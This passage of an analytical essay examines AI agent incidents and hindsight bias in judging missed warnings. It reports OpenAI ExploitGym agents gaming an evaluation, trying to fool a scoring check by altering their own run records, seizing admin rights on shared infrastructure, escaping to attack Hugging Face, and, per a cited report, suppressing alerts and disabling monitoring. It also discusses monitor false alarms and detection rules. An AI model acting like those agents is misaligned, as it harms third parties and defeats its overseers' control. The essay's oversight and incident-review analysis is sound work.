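When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, so this change would have caught Mythos 5. It would probably have missed the internal model, because in that incident the monitor reacted only to the reasoning, after the model had noticed and described the harm. Letting the monitor read the reasoning seems like an obvious mistake only when judged in hindsight from the Mythos 5 incident.

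A company could run the monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning, which would probably have caught all three incidents. But an honest agent's reasoning often explains why a suspicious command is harmless, so the version without it may raise many more false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how the false alarm rates of the two versions compare.

The success of the new blocking monitors is also weak evidence about future incidents. Anthropic built them after discovering the first three incidents, to detect the kind of behavior it had just seen. Hank Asher similarly designed his search for terrorists after the September 11 attacks.

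Anthropic already has most of what it needs for a better test. It could run each monitor on all 141,006 transcripts and count the flags on harmless runs. If a monitor caught all six harmful runs and flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each true one. If it flagged only 0.01% of the others, it would raise about 14 false alarms, few enough for people to read every flag.

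### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness couldn't be exploited in the way the task required. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. On the evening of July 8, one of them started a message board in the shared package store. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by July 13 the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

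The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret text for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR believes OpenAI had never built that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, such as replacing the software they were supposed to attack or altering the records of their own runs.

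The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks. Investigators emphasized different motives even though they had more than a thousand transcripts and knew the outcome. A monitor designed in June to detect theft of test answers might have missed some of what the agents were doing.

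METR examined how the agents behaved between July 7 and July 13. Its investigation didn't cover how OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings, so readers can't determine from it whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

### The alerts that OpenAI investigated

OpenAI had earlier warnings, and its staff looked into several of them. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. OpenAI says responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

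On July 5, after agents had overloaded the package store, responders found that the agents had taken control of it with administrator rights. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with some protections and reported the weakness to the company that makes the software. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on July 11.

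OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. For the June 27 alert, this understates the problem. The responders had already found the evaluation, the message board and the route through the network, so they had to decide what to do about them rather than find a faint signal among millions of trajectories.

Even a small chance of a break-in could have justified stopping the evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping and later rerunning it costs $20,000, that a break-in costs $5 million, and that stopping would prevent the break-in. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.4%. Responders who had just found agents using a forbidden route could reasonably have put the chance higher than that.

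In the staff's defense, agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts the on-call team had seen come to nothing. The July 5 response was substantial, and the agents later escaped through a different weakness that nobody had known about. But by then OpenAI knew that its agents would take over shared infrastructure to get around a restriction, and fixing one route didn't change that behavior. The leaders responsible for incident response also hadn't learned why the message board mattered, which resembles the CIA's failure to pass on what it knew.

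OpenAI says, based on its own after-the-fact test, that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Like Anthropic, it doesn't give the number of false alerts. That number matters more now that OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule would cause little disruption if such alerts came once a month, but if they came ten times a night, staff would probably start closing them too quickly.

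### Was the attack foreseeable?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks.

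California needs evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and how they responded, such as the records from June 27, to show that the company ignored a sign. To show that OpenAI should have noticed a sign it missed, California also needs to know how often that sign appeared in harmless runs.

Much of California's foreseeability claim doesn't depend on whether anyone could have picked out the right trajectory. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A company can foresee that some agent will eventually break out without being able to predict which one. Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment suggests that people will still overestimate in hindsight how clear that general risk was.

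California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Incidents from before the attack would be good evidence that OpenAI could have expected another, but later ones can't show what it should have expected in July.

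The same limit applies to evidence described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Unless OpenAI knew this before July, the evidence is relevant to the changes California wants the court to order but does little to show whether the attack was foreseeable.

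OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it is a weak argument that the problem was unforeseeable. If every lab had identified the problem before July, it would have been easier to foresee.

### How to review a missed warning fairly

A company can test whether it should have caught an incident, instead of asking people who already know how it ended.

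1. Write the detection rule using only information from before the incident. Ideally, the people who write it haven't heard what happened. Record every rule they propose, because someone who tries 100 rules and keeps the one that works has used the outcome after all.
2. Run the rule on all traffic from the period, including teams and tools that had nothing to do with the incident.
3. Count the other matches, and check how high the incident ranks if the rule gives a score.
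4. Cut each matching trajectory off where the rule first matched. Give reviewers the one from the incident mixed with others, without telling them how any of them ended.
5. Compare the number of matches with the number of flags that reviewers could have read at the time.

Language models have an advantage in the first and fourth steps because people can't forget a famous incident they have read about. A model whose training data ended before the incident has no information about the outcome, as long as the company keeps it out of the prompt.

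Here is an example with invented numbers. In four weeks, a company's agents produce 8 million trajectories, and one agent breaks into another company's server. Reviewers could have read 800 flags in that time. Critics point out that the agent had scanned the network and later created an administrator account on a shared machine. The company asks five engineers who know nothing about the incident to propose rules. For each of the two signs, it then has a separate group of ten reviewers read 12 matching trajectories, one of which is from the incident.

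| | Scanned the network | Created an administrator account |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who proposed the rule | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Matching trajectories | 24,000 | 12 |
| Share that reviewers could have read | 3.3% | 100% |
| Reviewers who escalated the incident | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Chance of catching it with this rule | 2% | 90% |

A rule that flagged network scans would almost certainly not have caught the incident, though it was easy to think of. The reviewers also escalated an average of 3 of the 11 harmless trajectories that contained a scan. At that rate, reading 800 matches would have produced about 218 false escalations, each needing more investigation. Blaming the reviewers for overlooking the scan would be unfair.

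The administrator account would have been an excellent warning, but only two of the five engineers thought of it. If the company's security policy already required an alert for new administrator accounts, the company should have caught the incident. Without such a policy, requiring that alert is a good rule for the future, but its absence is a weaker basis for blame. If someone had opened an alert about this account and closed it without checking, the number of matches would hardly matter.

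The company can also measure hindsight bias in its own review. It tells ten more reviewers about the break-in, gives them the trajectory with the network scan and asks whether they would have escalated it. If all ten say yes, compared with six of the ten who didn't know the outcome, the bias has added 40 percentage points.

A low chance of detection can still be management's fault if the review budget was too small. Reading all 24,000 scans would have cost $1.2 million at $50 each. Reviewers would have had a 60% chance of recognizing a $5 million harm in time to prevent it, for an expected benefit of $3 million, so the larger budget looks worthwhile.

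But the company chose these four weeks because they contained an incident. If only one in ten four-week periods contains an incident, reading all the scans would cost $12 million for every $3 million of harm prevented. The review should also cover periods without incidents, because otherwise almost any warning will look worth following.
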